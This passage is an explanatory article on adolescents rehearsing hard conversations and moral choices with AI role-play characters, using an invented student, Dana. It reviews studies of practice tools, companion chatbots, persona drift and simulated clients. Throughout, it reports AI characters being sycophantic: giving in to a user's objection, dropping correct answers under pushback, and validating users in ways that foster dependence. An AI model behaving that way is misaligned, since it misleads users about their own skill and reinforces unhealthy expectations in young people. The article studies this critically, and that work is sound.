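# Practising social skills and ethical decisions with AI characters: what adolescents can learn and what they risk

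## What practising with an AI character involves

Practising with an AI character means talking with a chatbot that plays another person, such as a classmate, teacher or boss, to rehearse a hard conversation or a moral choice before facing it in real life. Trainers have long used human partners for this. Negotiators act out disputes, and medical students interview people who play patients. Good partners are scarce and cost money, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can play the part at any hour. The *AI character*, or persona, is the role that someone instructs the model to play. A *practice tool* is a system built to train a specific skill through role-play, usually with a set scenario, feedback and an end point.

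### The copied project

In an invented example, Dana is 15 and has found that Leo, who is in her history group, handed in her part of the project as his own. She wants to tell their teacher, Ms Harris, without sounding vindictive, and after that she will have to face Leo. She opens a practice tool on a school laptop.

She first sees the scenario, which sets out who is involved, what has happened, and her goal, which is to report the copying clearly and without insults. It also fixes facts that the conversation should not change, such as that Leo did copy and that Ms Harris does not know yet. In *Lilo*, a group-chat simulator for children aged 9 to 11, the designers fixed the quarrel in advance so that every child would meet the same conflict and practise the same skills (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026).

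The character follows written instructions that Dana never reads. They might describe Ms Harris as fair, short of time and wary of accusations, and tell the model to ask for evidence, avoid promising punishment, and soften only when Dana gives specifics. Lilo's designers specified six things for each character: its identity, role in the conversation, personality, manner of speaking, teaching aim, and rules for how its behaviour should change in response to what the child does.

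The exchange then proceeds turn by turn. Dana types that Leo is a cheat and everyone knows it. Ms Harris answers that this is a serious accusation and asks what Dana has actually seen. Dana tries again, saying that the shared document shows she wrote the section on Sunday and that Leo's version has the same three paragraphs. Ms Harris asks whether Dana ever gave Leo the file. Dana did, "for ideas", and had not expected the question. In the second scene the model plays Leo, who is angry, insists that he had permission, and is afraid of failing the course.

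A coach, separate from both characters, comments during the conversation. After Dana's first message, the coach points out in a box beside the chat that "cheat" judges a person, and suggests that she describe what she saw. In *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) called the character the AI Partner and the coach the AI Mentor. A partner may need to be unfair or misinformed, because people are, but a mentor's advice has to rest on sound knowledge of the skill. Lilo keeps the coach's messages out of the text that its peer characters receive, so they cannot react to the coaching. Some tools have only one of the two roles. CARE, for example, coaches novice peer counsellors by suggesting replies, but has no character.

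When the scene ends, Dana gets a review of the whole conversation, covering what worked and what to try next time. Some tools also let users go back. In *Rehearsal*, a conflict trainer tested on adults (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023), users can restart the scene or see how the other side might have answered a different message.

### How a model plays a part, and why it tends to agree

A language model estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. A chat program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To create Ms Harris, the practice tool puts her description at the top of that text, before Dana's first message. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explained in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the most plausible continuation is then whatever a person fitting the description would say.

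They compared the result to improvised theatre rather than to an actor who has studied a part, and illustrated the difference with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, plays the game to the end and then regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, unless the scenario fixes Leo's motives, he may have panicked over a deadline in one run and thought he had permission in the next.

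Dana's messages also become part of the text, so enough anger or pleading can shift the character away from the role the designers wrote. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, reports that a one-line prompt is enough to assign a role, but that stable personality and consistent behaviour are hard to guarantee. Ziems and colleagues suspected that models also give less weight to their opening instructions as a conversation gets longer.

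The model's training also pulls the character it plays towards helping the user. Developers normally train the raw text predictor further before releasing it, first on examples of good answers to requests (instruction tuning) and then usually on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes this training as refining one particular character, a knowledgeable and helpful Assistant. So the model that plays Ms Harris has already had a great deal of training in being useful to whoever is typing. In ordinary use that often means accepting the user's account, but a teacher who hears an accusation has no obligation to accept Dana's.

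*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the user more than is warranted. In the example, Dana tells Ms Harris that she is being unfair, and Ms Harris immediately apologises and promises to fail Leo.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate agreeable answers higher, so preference training rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds on this explanation (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training). But the explanation looks incomplete. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three openly documented models after each stage of training. On a test of how far a model's advice protects the user's self-image, scores rose from 41–53% before instruction tuning to 75–84% after it, and the finished models scored within three points of their instruction-tuned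 versions.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Dana's protest. After a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they objected without giving a reason. Raw predictors mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training abandoned the correct answer more often than the raw predictor it came from.

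Both teams tested fairly small models that were answering questions, not playing teachers. Their results support the idea that models tend to agree with users, but provide little evidence of how strong that tendency is in any given practice tool. Designers do encounter the problem. Shaikh and colleagues gave quick agreement as one reason for not simply asking a model to act out a quarrel. Instead, Rehearsal first selects a conflict strategy for the character, such as a threat or an appeal to the rules, and then generates a line to fit.

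### Practice tools and companion chatbots

A *companion chatbot* is a system built for an open-ended, continuing relationship with the user. The California law SB 243 (2025) defines such products partly by their capacity to meet a user's social needs and to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The same underlying model could power either kind of product, and the difference lies in what the makers build around it.

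| | Practice tool | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a named skill, such as reporting a problem without insults | Company, comfort, entertainment |
| Length | One scene; about 20 minutes in Lilo | Open-ended, over weeks or months |
| Memory | Often kept within the session | Carried from one conversation to the next |
| Feedback | A coach comments on what the user wrote | Usually none on skill; replies tend to validate |
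| End point | A goal or a time limit closes the scene | None |

The feedback row matters most for learning. Michael Robb, a researcher at the US non-profit Common Sense Media, said in Education Week (2025) that real interaction naturally includes disagreement and friction, whereas companies develop companions to "be agreeable and validating". If Leo forgives Dana in his first reply, she gets no practice at handling friction.

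Real use does not always fit the table neatly. Dana could ask a general chatbot to pretend to be her teacher, but this Ms Harris would have no fixed scenario, separate coach or ending. She could also find a teacher character on a companion app. Robb lists role-played conversations with fictional characters as one of the uses of companions. Such improvising is common. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a US survey, 40% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, and ChatGPT was the product young people most often named as their main one. Good results from a practice tool therefore may not apply to what most teenagers are doing.

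### Acting like a person and seeming to be one

*Behavioural realism* is how closely a character's reactions match a real person's, including resistance, misunderstanding and offence. Ms Harris, for example, behaves realistically if she bristles at the word "cheat" and wants to see the document. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of a simulated legal witness, shows one way to test for this. The researchers put five increasingly accusatory leading premises to a cooperative witness and checked whether the character kept cooperating within limits, or instead refused outright or agreed to everything.

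*Human-like cues* are signals that invite the user to treat the system as a person. They encourage *anthropomorphism*, in which the user attributes human feelings, intentions or awareness to the system. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) gives "I'm sad" as an example of a cue and groups statements about the system's place in a teenager's relationships separately. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks 14 such behaviours and similarly separates human-like claims about the system itself from behaviours that build a relationship with the user. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes relational statements such as "I love you" and "You are one of my favorite users".

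A character can be realistic without professing affection for the user, and the reverse is also true. Ms Harris can be sceptical, tired and believable without ever suggesting that the software cares about Dana, while a companion can profess love every evening and never disagree. The two can overlap, because a realistic Leo has feelings within the story. His line "I'm scared my dad will find out" is part of the scene, whereas "I missed you yesterday", said by the app to Dana, places an emotional demand on her that continues after the scene ends. The wording alone will not always show the difference, so it helps to ask whether the line is addressed to someone in the scene or to Dana herself.

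### What could change for Dana

Suppose that on Thursday she goes to the real Ms Harris and, with no laptop open, describes what she saw and leaves out the insult. That would be *transfer*, the later use of a practised skill, unaided, with real people. Shaikh and colleagues looked for transfer in adults by placing them, after training, in a live conflict with a person working for the researchers.

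*Self-efficacy* is an adolescent's belief that she can handle a conversation. She may feel confident and still blurt out an accusation such as "cheat". Researchers usually measure self-efficacy by questionnaire, as Elbaum and colleagues did with 9- to 11-year-olds, but an increase in self-efficacy does not mean that her skills have improved.

*Calibration* is how closely a judgement of performance matches the performance itself, whether the judgement is Dana's or the AI's. An AI coach that gives nine out of ten to a message an experienced teacher would find accusing is badly calibrated, and Dana will be too if she believes the score. *Ethical sensitivity* means noticing that a situation raises a moral question and whom it affects. Dana shows it when she realises that sending Leo the file "for ideas" bears on how much blame he deserves.

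Problems can also arise after the practice has served its purpose. *Emotional dependence* means needing the chatbot for comfort or stability and feeling distress when it is unavailable. For example, Dana cannot settle at night until she has talked to the Leo character, and she panics when the site is down. *Overreliance* means relying on the chatbot for judgement, wording or company so much that one's own skill or contact with people suffers. For example, Dana pastes every quarrel with a friend into the chat before she replies, and after some months she no longer trusts her own wording.

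In the experiments, a control group is a set of comparable people who get no practice, or who get something else such as a lecture, so that researchers can see how much would have changed without the practice. An effect size (d) is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Four questions then need evidence. Does Dana handle such a conversation better than she would have after reading a page of advice? Does the improvement carry over to Ms Harris's classroom? Is the coach's feedback on what she wrote accurate, including when she is partly at fault? And once she has had the talk, does she stop using the tool, or keep going back to it instead of talking to people?

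## The arguments for and against rehearsing with a simulated person

The argument for giving Dana a practice tool runs as follows:

1. Social skills improve with repeated practice and prompt feedback.
2. Adolescents get too little of this practice with real people, and mistakes there can cost them friends.
3. An AI character can supply it, since it is patient and private, and the learner can start again as often as she likes.
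4. What she learns with the character carries over to real people.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect the tool to help. Most of the disagreement is about whether the gains carry over and what Dana might lose in the meantime.

### Role-play before chatbots

Research Press' *Skillstreaming the Adolescent Overview 2026* (2026) describes a programme that counsellors and others use to teach adolescents 50 skills through modelling, role-playing, performance feedback and generalization, or transfer. Tanaka, Iwasaka and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Self-Efficacy and Summary Feedback in Automated Social Skills Training*, automated a similar sequence, Bellack's method, which ends with homework. Most sessions of PEHIA, the teenagers' programme in *Pilot Study on the Effects of the Teaching Interpersonal Skills Program*, open with a review of the last homework and close with a new assignment.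 Leaders who hold two sessions a week leave two or three days between them so that participants have time to do the homework. All of these programmes include role-play and a later step in which participants use the skill outside the session.

Studies of human-led practice show positive but modest results. *Psychoeducation Intervention Effectiveness to Improve Social Skills in Young People with ADHD*, a meta-analysis, found small gains in parents' and teachers' ratings of social skills. The successful programmes combined role-play with group work and problem solving, so it is hard to tell how much the role-play contributed. For autistic adolescents, *Considerations and Perspectives on Interventions to Improve Social Cognition in Adolescents* describes the overall benefits of social skills groups as modest, and distinguishes learning a skill in the group from using it elsewhere. The evidence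 from human-led practice therefore gives some support to the first premise, but is a reason for caution about the last.

The claim that practice is scarce is easier to defend. Ziems and colleagues point out that practising with peers works only if the peers are experienced, and that some conversations are unsafe to learn by trial and error. Teenagers' errors can also be very public. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), a recorded panel, the researcher Alison Lee described a high school student whose group chat went silent after she argued with a friend. The others had started a new chat without her, and she then saw a post of them all together, captioned "real ones only".

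In a separate interview that the Center for the Developing Adolescent published with the panel, Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old who built a relationship-advice app called AskElle, gave this kind of exposure as a reason to practise in private first. Liemandt said that a teenager who is convinced that a crush hates every word they say can't pay attention to the crush, and needs some basic confidence first. Liemandt's evidence is messages from grateful users, which Liemandt acknowledged involve some selection bias.

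Tanaka and colleagues list several properties that make computers suitable for practising social skills. Computers are predictable, let people work at their own pace, allow repetition until the learner reaches the goal, and make no social demands. The absence of social demands may be what gets an anxious person to begin, although the learner is practising in order to meet such demands.

The partner may not need to be very good, either. Ziems and colleagues start their scale of practice partners with a rubber duck, because explaining a problem aloud to an object helps people find their own mistakes. They liken current AI partners to untrained peers acting out situations they have never been in. The top of the scale is a "standardized partner", modelled on the people medical schools train to play the same patient consistently. Ziems and colleagues reserve high-risk uses, such as therapy training,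 for partners of that quality.

### Whether a success with a character counts

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered an explanation of how practice in one place can change behaviour in another. His paper *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) distinguishes outcome expectations from efficacy expectations. Dana may believe that Ms Harris would give a calm, specific complaint a fair hearing, which is an outcome expectation, but doubt that she could stay calm and specific, which is an efficacy expectation. That doubt may stop her from ever making the complaint. In Bandura's theory, efficacy expectations influence whether people attempt something, how much effort they make and how long they persist when it goes badly.

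People draw these expectations from four sources: their own successes, watching others succeed, encouragement, and their bodily state, such as a racing heart. A practice tool could supply all four. Dana gets through the scene, the coach shows her a sample reply and tells her she is ready, and by the third attempt her hands have stopped shaking. But Bandura considered a person's own successes especially influential and encouragement weak, because a single bad experience can undo encouragement. So the case for role-play over a page of advice depends mainly on whether Dana sees getting through a scene with a simulated teacher as her own success.

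Bandura gave several reasons why succeeding in rehearsal might not make people more confident in their abilities. People learn nothing new about themselves from succeeding at an easy task, so if Ms Harris gives in at once, Dana has no reason to think better of her own abilities. Sycophancy therefore spoils the practice even if it does no other harm. People can also act boldly where they know they are safe and keep all their doubts about less safe places. And the more help they have, the more likely they are to credit it for their success. If the coach supplied the sentence that worked, Dana may reasonably credit the coach's skill rather than her own.

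In the phobia treatments that Bandura reviewed, patients who practised by imagining what they feared became physically calmer about the imagined threat, but not about the real one. Patients who practised with the real thing became calmer about both. A conversation with an AI character falls somewhere between the two. Dana actually has to answer what the character says, but nobody's opinion of her depends on her answer. The comparison with phobia treatment is imperfect because a phobic patient usually needs to lose a fear, while Dana also needs to learn what to say.

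Bandura's remedy was to give plenty of help at first, then withdraw it, and then have people succeed alone in varied circumstances. For Dana, that could mean one scene with the coach, another without, a third with a more hostile teacher, and then a small complaint to a real person. Homework in the older programmes serves much the same purpose. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites a field experiment in which high school mathematics students practised with an AI tutor. Students who used an ordinary chat interface did better while they had it but worse after it was removed, and a version that gave hints reduced this harm. Although the experiment tested mathematics rather than conversation, it shows that good performance with help can be a poor guide to what a student can do alone.

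### The displacement argument

Critics start from what adolescents learn in real relationships. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has studied teenage relationships for 20 years, starting with filming couples as they talked about jealousy. Ha told the Center for the Developing Adolescent's panel that one partner might forbid the other to talk to someone. The other might give in or protest, and that response changes what the first partner tries next. Teenagers build up a repertoire from many such exchanges and carry it into later relationships. Ha said that the lab's data link the way people learn to handle conflict and boundaries to their mental health and the quality of their later relationships. This association doesn't establish cause, because some teenagers may already have advantages that help them both to handle conflict and to do well later.

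*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* proposes that when another person reacts in a way a teenager did not expect, the mismatch prompts her to revise her assumptions and adjust what she does. Dana, for example, expects Leo to be ashamed, finds that he thinks he had permission, and has to think again. But an AI character that surprises her can produce the same mismatch, so this part of the argument counts against agreeable chatbots and largely does not apply to ones that push back.

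A more serious objection is that an AI character has no needs. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, argue that an AI system may disagree with a child but has no feelings to hurt and never needs comforting. They write mainly about young children, but their point applies to older ones too. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint in JAMA Pediatrics, likewise observes that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice. An expert in Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* warns that children therefore get no chance to be supportive themselves. Liemandt, who favours practising with AI, accepts much of this. Opening up to a chatbot does not teach a teenager to open up to a person, because a person may come to see her differently, while a chat can be deleted.

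This seems right, and it limits what a practice tool can teach. Dana can rehearse an apology to the simulated Leo, but she cannot learn from him what it is like to have hurt a friend and to wait a week for an answer. She may still learn something from the rehearsal, as medical students do when they interview actors playing patients.

Ha and four co-authors, two of them high school students aged 16 and 17, made the argument most fully in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health in June 2026. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes the two risks they named.

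*Relational displacement* occurs when adolescents talk to an AI in place of other people. A teenager who avoids difficult discussions with friends, family or a partner may miss the chance to build skills that help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness. In consultations, young people described peers who went to a chatbot for validation after arguing with a partner. They also mentioned asking AI instead of a classmate for homework help, which suggests that displacement can remove ordinary contact as well as hard conversations.

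*Maladaptive relational learning* means acquiring unrealistic expectations of people. AI systems often respond immediately and validate users consistently, so young users may come to expect the same from friends and partners. Any unhealthy ideas they already hold about relationships may also grow stronger. The authors warn that, over time, this could leave them more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. On the panel, Ha gave the example of a teenager who wants more control over a partner and finds a chatbot that agrees.

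Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) correctly describes its source as a peer-reviewed commentary. The commentary draws on survey data and a youth advisory board, and did not include a trial. One of the surveys it cites found that 42% of respondents had used chatbots for friendship-related purposes, which shows that the behaviour is common but not that it replaced anything.

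Whether a chatbot displaces human contact depends on what the teenager would have done without it. In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, Figueroa (2026) asked a 15-year-old boy what he would have done about health symptoms without a chatbot, and he said he would probably have asked his mother. This is a clear case of a machine taking a parent's place. In Dana's case, the tool has delayed a real conversation if she would otherwise have gone straight to Ms Harris, but it has displaced very little if she would have said nothing and resented Leo until June. Ha and colleagues allow for cases like the second, saying that AI may help teenagers who are rural, disabled, LGBTQIA+ or without access to counselling, and that a well-designed system could direct adolescents back towards people.

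Good design can reduce the risk of maladaptive learning from practice tools more easily than the risk of displacement. A character that argues back gives Dana little reason to expect endless agreement from her friends. But Stanford Medicine (2025) warns that teenagers might use companions to avoid real social challenges, and they could use a practice tool the same way, since they can always rehearse once more before the real thing. This would matter because, according to Bandura's theory, people who avoid what they fear never get the experience that would correct the fear, and their skills fall further behind.

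### The cues that worried experts

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* helps narrow down which chatbot features might cause these problems. It is a March 2026 synthesis of expert opinion, based on consultations, a two-day workshop of industry staff, child-safety groups and academics, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum. It describes three kinds of cue that may shape a teenager's trust and reliance: anthropomorphic cues, relational cues (claims about a bond with the user), and interactional cues (how the system behaves in the moment, such as whether it flatters the user or prompts them to think).

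In one exercise, workshop groups wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous of her other friends. Both replies recommended a calm talk and suggested almost the same wording for it. The plainer reply ended by suggesting that she talk to a trusted adult. In the other, the speaker claimed to have been through the same thing "at your age", promised to be there for her, and asked her to report back so they could plan her next message together. Participants consistently judged the second kind of reply riskier, although the advice was equally sound.

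They also agreed that systems for users under 18 should not engage in romantic role-play, encourage exclusivity, obscure the fact that they are not human, agree by default, or use language that discourages leaving. They did not agree on how much warmth is acceptable or whether a fictional character may claim physical sensations. The second question directly affects practice tools.

All of this is informed judgement. The participants wrote the replies themselves, playing chatbots, and nobody measured whether teenagers trusted or relied on one version more. The synthesis states that it offers no causal proof about long-term outcomes. Kim (2025) has since tested a similar contrast in an experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds and their parents.

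### Is realism a single dial?

If greater realism always increased both learning and attachment, every change that made Ms Harris better for practice would also make her harder to leave. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) comes close to this view when it warns that the same features that make companions feel supportive risk crowding out real relationships.

The features it lists are high responsiveness, persistent memory and prompts of intimacy. None of them makes Ms Harris harder to convince, which depends on behavioural realism. The workshop exercise varied the relational cues, and the advice stayed almost the same. A designer could instead leave those cues out and vary how stubborn the character is. Constant agreement encourages attachment because it is part of what makes a companion pleasant, but it makes practice useless.

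So it should be possible to build a character that resists like a person and never claims to care like one. But teenagers may still become attached to it. Leo's anger may be useful only because Dana half-forgets that nobody is angry, and the same lapse could lead her to become attached to him. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* reports that many teenagers know a chatbot is not a person and still feel that it is someone. Resistance could also make a character more appealing, because a sceptical teacher's approval may please Dana more if she has had to earn it.

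An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would build four versions of the same scene, in which the character either resists or gives in, and either expresses affection for the user or doesn't. They would randomly assign adolescents to the versions, then measure their attachment to the character and their performance in a later conversation with a real person. The claim that the two kinds of realism can be separated would be wrong if resistance alone raised attachment about as much as affection did, or if resistance improved performance only when the character expressed affection.

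### Predictions that a study could check

| Measure | Practice argument | Displacement argument |
|---|---|---|
| A hard conversation with a real person, weeks later and without the tool | Better than after reading advice | No better, and worse after long use |
| Difficult conversations attempted with friends, family and teachers | More, as confidence grows | Fewer, as rehearsal takes their place |
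| Use of the tool after the real conversation | Falls away | Continues or spreads to smaller matters |
| Reaction when a friend disagrees | Calmer, with more attempts at repair | Less tolerant, with more withdrawal |

Both sides could be partly right. Dana might handle hard conversations better but have fewer of them. A trial that ended with one staged conversation would show the improvement but not the drop in number, so researchers would need to score conversations and also count them for months.

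Ha is leading a study that could supply some of this evidence. The team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will follow them for 18 months using data from their phones. The data should show whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after a relationship deteriorates. It will be harder to show that one caused the other, because teenagers choose how much they use AI. Lee reported to the panel that, in a survey of young people, feeling unable to be open with others predicted problematic AI use better than having few connections did. Teenagers who already find honesty difficult may be most drawn to practising in private, so a fair test has to assign the tool at random.

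## Do AI characters behave like real people? Tests of the simulations

Researchers can test how an AI character reacts before anyone uses it to learn. They ask people who know the real situation to judge the character, compare its words with records of real conversations, or check whether it replies differently to good and bad messages. Nearly all these tests concern adult or clinical roles, such as therapy clients and legal witnesses, so they apply to a simulated teacher or classmate only by analogy.

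### Too polite and too quickly comforted

Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, used the model GPT-4o to simulate a distressed client for peer supporters, who are trained helpers without a clinical licence. Twelve peer supporters each had a text conversation with the client. Six mental health professionals then watched recordings of two conversations each. They called the client natural in eight of the 12, but their median score for realism was 3.5 out of 7.

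Five of the six found the client's writing too polished. One called the client "too perfect", and another said it was implausibly easy to calm. Real people in distress hesitate, dwell on their feelings and turn down suggestions, but in one session this client accepted the first suggestion and became cheerful within 11 minutes. In another session, it asked the supporter how they were doing.

The peer supporters rated the simulated client as more realistic than the professionals did, at 4.8 on average against 3.8. This gap is worrying because the supporters were the ones practising. The professionals also criticised much of what the supporters had written, especially advice that came too early, and one suspected that a supporter had mistaken the client's agreement for progress. So a character's agreeableness may both appeal to learners and keep them from noticing their own mistakes. Six judges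 and 12 conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but users of newer models have made similar complaints. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers, ranging from master's students to faculty, tried out their interview questions on simulated interviewees played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They judged the answers against their own experience of interviewing. Nine raised concerns that the simulations made interviewing easier than it really is. One hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions because the answers had already covered everything, while real interviewees tend to let things out "bit by bit".

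The rehearsals were still useful. The same researcher noticed that none of the simulated answers mentioned accountability, and added a question about it. An easy character might similarly help Dana work out what to say.

### Characters that fade

An AI character can also start out convincing and gradually stop behaving like the person it is meant to play. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend, played by another model, about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four AI judges scored how strongly the student showed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders of the role, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

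The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- A two-sentence prompt to remember the role slowed the later decline by 22–27%, compared with no reminder.
- Repeating the whole character description slowed it by 35–38%.
- In the third version, a separate model compared the student's latest messages with its early ones and wrote a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the score still ended at 18.9.

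The evidence has two weaknesses. The same four models that played the student also judged the messages, although they did so without seeing the role instructions. The study also had no real students for comparison. A real teenager might move on to something else after complaining about lost homework for ten minutes, so some of the decline may be ordinary conversation. The study shows convincingly that the portrayal changes, but it is weaker evidence that all of the change is unrealistic.

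Dana would find the change hard to notice. If Ms Harris's scepticism wears off by her tenth reply, Dana will probably think she has persuaded her.

### Convincing answers, flattened people

*Reading Between The Lines* covers depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before a trial. The researchers based simulated witnesses on 300 transcripts from opioid litigation. Three lawyers read pairs of short passages, one real and one generated, without knowing which was which, and chose the more plausible one. A junior lawyer chose the simulation in 30% of cases and the real testimony in 20%, and called most of the rest ties. A senior litigator was almost evenly split. The third lawyer, who had worked on simulated depositions before and knew the habits of AI-generated text, chose the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases and called the other five ties.

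In the test with five increasingly accusatory premises, none of the simulated witnesses accepted all five, although 27% began to resist earlier than the designers intended.

Over longer stretches, the simulated testimony looked less human. The researchers tracked each witness's emotion through the questioning with a computed measure they describe as exploratory, and it changed more smoothly and within a narrower range in the simulated testimony than in the real testimony. This may be partly because the software updates six numbers after each question, including the witness's composure and agreeableness, and then gradually returns them to that witness's normal level. A teenager's argument can swing much more, from an apology to an insult and back within a minute.

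Simulated people also differ too little from one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in symptom questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. A real person with depression may sleep badly but concentrate well, whereas the models tended to report a moderate amount of nearly everything. On a depression questionnaire, they answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10–15% for comparable real people.

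One explanation is that a model told only "moderate depression" gives each question the answer typical of that label. People who fake a condition are more realistic. In an earlier study, researchers asked uninjured university students to fake an injury for money. These students denied symptoms about 90% as often as injured students with the same scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often.

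The models also exaggerated severity, typically scoring 12 when told to be mildly depressed, on a scale where mild means 5 to 9. These results show how the models answered a questionnaire, not how they behave in an argument, but they suggest that a designer who writes only "a slightly annoyed friend" may get a friend who is the same every time and angrier than intended. Details from real people help. When the researchers gave a model a real symptom profile to put into words, interviews recovered half to two thirds of the missing variation.

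### When every approach works

A character can be a bad practice partner even if every line it speaks sounds right. Dana learns by changing her message and seeing how the reply changes. If "Leo is a cheat" and a calm account of the shared document both persuade Ms Harris, Dana learns that insults work.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this failing directly. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of pressing them. The researchers had GPT-5.2 play smokers, using 83 profiles drawn from conversations with real smokers. It also played three counsellors, one of them instructed to be pushy and confrontational.

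Ordinary simulated smokers, which had their whole profile from the start, committed to a next step in 89% of conversations with the pushy counsellor, compared with 94% and 100% for the two better counsellors. A learner practising with these clients would have had almost no way to tell good counselling from bad.

The researchers then built clients who had to be persuaded in stages. The client first voices reasons for and against quitting, then leans towards change, and only then discusses what to do. Software releases at most one new fact from the client's profile per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for it. If the counsellor argues, the client refuses or objects. If the counsellor keeps demanding a commitment too early, the client ends the conversation. With these clients, the pushy counsellor succeeded in 0% of conversations, and the other two in 23% and 99%.

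The 99% figure is inflated because that counsellor received signals from the software that controlled the client. The comparison between 0% and 23% is fairer, but it doesn't show that the stricter client is more realistic, since some real smokers may respond to a push. With the same counsellor, 47% of the staged clients' replies and 55% of the ordinary clients' replies also introduced facts that were not in the available profile, compared with 7% of the real smokers' replies. A simulated Leo could likewise invent a text message giving him permission, and Dana would have to respond to it.

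Other designers instruct the character to respond to the user's behaviour. In *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) told simulated patients to open up when a therapist took them seriously, and to become defensive or even leave when the therapist belittled them. *Conversation Coach* (2026), a voice tool in which managers rehearse annual reviews, assigns the simulated employee a defensive, withdrawn or distressed reaction and tells the model to maintain it consistently. This should keep the employee from giving in too early, but taken literally, the instruction would also make the employee react the same way to a tactful manager as to a clumsy one.

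The simulated witnesses in *Reading Between The Lines* came closer to what a learner needs. They answered open questions in 176 words on average and closed questions in 87. Nearly all of the hostile witnesses eventually gave a usable answer under questioning designed to get one, and nearly all of them still sounded hostile. Ms Harris could similarly agree to look at the document while staying annoyed about the accusation.

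### Giving a character reasons to resist

A designer can simply tell a model to be difficult, but the resistance may then come at the wrong moments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tried to give a simulated therapy client, ResistClient, motives for resisting:

1. A model summarised 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions as client profiles, covering each person's problem, its background and recent trigger, what kept it going and what helped them cope.
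2. The model looked for remarks by the counsellor that were likely to provoke that particular client. It rewrote the client's next reply as resistance, for example by making it defensive or evasive, and recorded the reason.
3. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the rewritten sessions.
4. In further training, they rewarded the model for reasoning before it replied. It had to consider the client's profile, then the situation, then choose a reaction. Counsellors scored each step and checked that the reply matched the reasoning.

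Counsellors then rated whole sessions for realism. ResistClient scored 2.39 out of 3, against 1.87 to 2.01 for three earlier simulators. Its clients cooperated in 61% of their replies, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ, the most compliant of the others. More resistance alone did not make a client realistic. Another simulator, which made its clients less receptive, had them cooperate in 62% of replies but scored only 2.01, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the clients' repetitive reactions.

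A comparison with four large general models supports the same conclusion. When given a description of resistance, these models resisted about as often as ResistClient did. But their resistance was less well timed, with only 47–59% of it matching the reactions in the dataset, compared with 70% for ResistClient.

This comparison favours ResistClient, because the test profiles came from the dataset used to train it. The same four counsellors checked the labels and rated the results. The researchers acknowledge that resistance may look different outside China.

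Ratings of realism also vary from study to study. Liu and colleagues' counsellors rated Patient-Ψ the least realistic of the four simulators, slightly below AnnaAgent. In *PatientAct* (2026), human raters put Patient-Ψ second on most measures and ahead of AnnaAgent. An AI judge in the same study ranked the simulators differently again. A small lead in one study is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is more realistic, and designers who use only an AI judge may improve the wrong things.

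### Two characters in a quarrel

In *Simulating Couple Conflict*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a couple for trainee therapists to practise with. Alex criticises and demands, and Jordan goes quiet or gets defensive, which makes Alex demand more. Psychologists call this the demand–withdraw pattern. The researchers used earlier studies, interviews with two therapists and seven transcripts of real sessions to divide a session into six stages: greeting, raising the problem, escalation, calming down, telling each other directly what they feel, and wrapping up.

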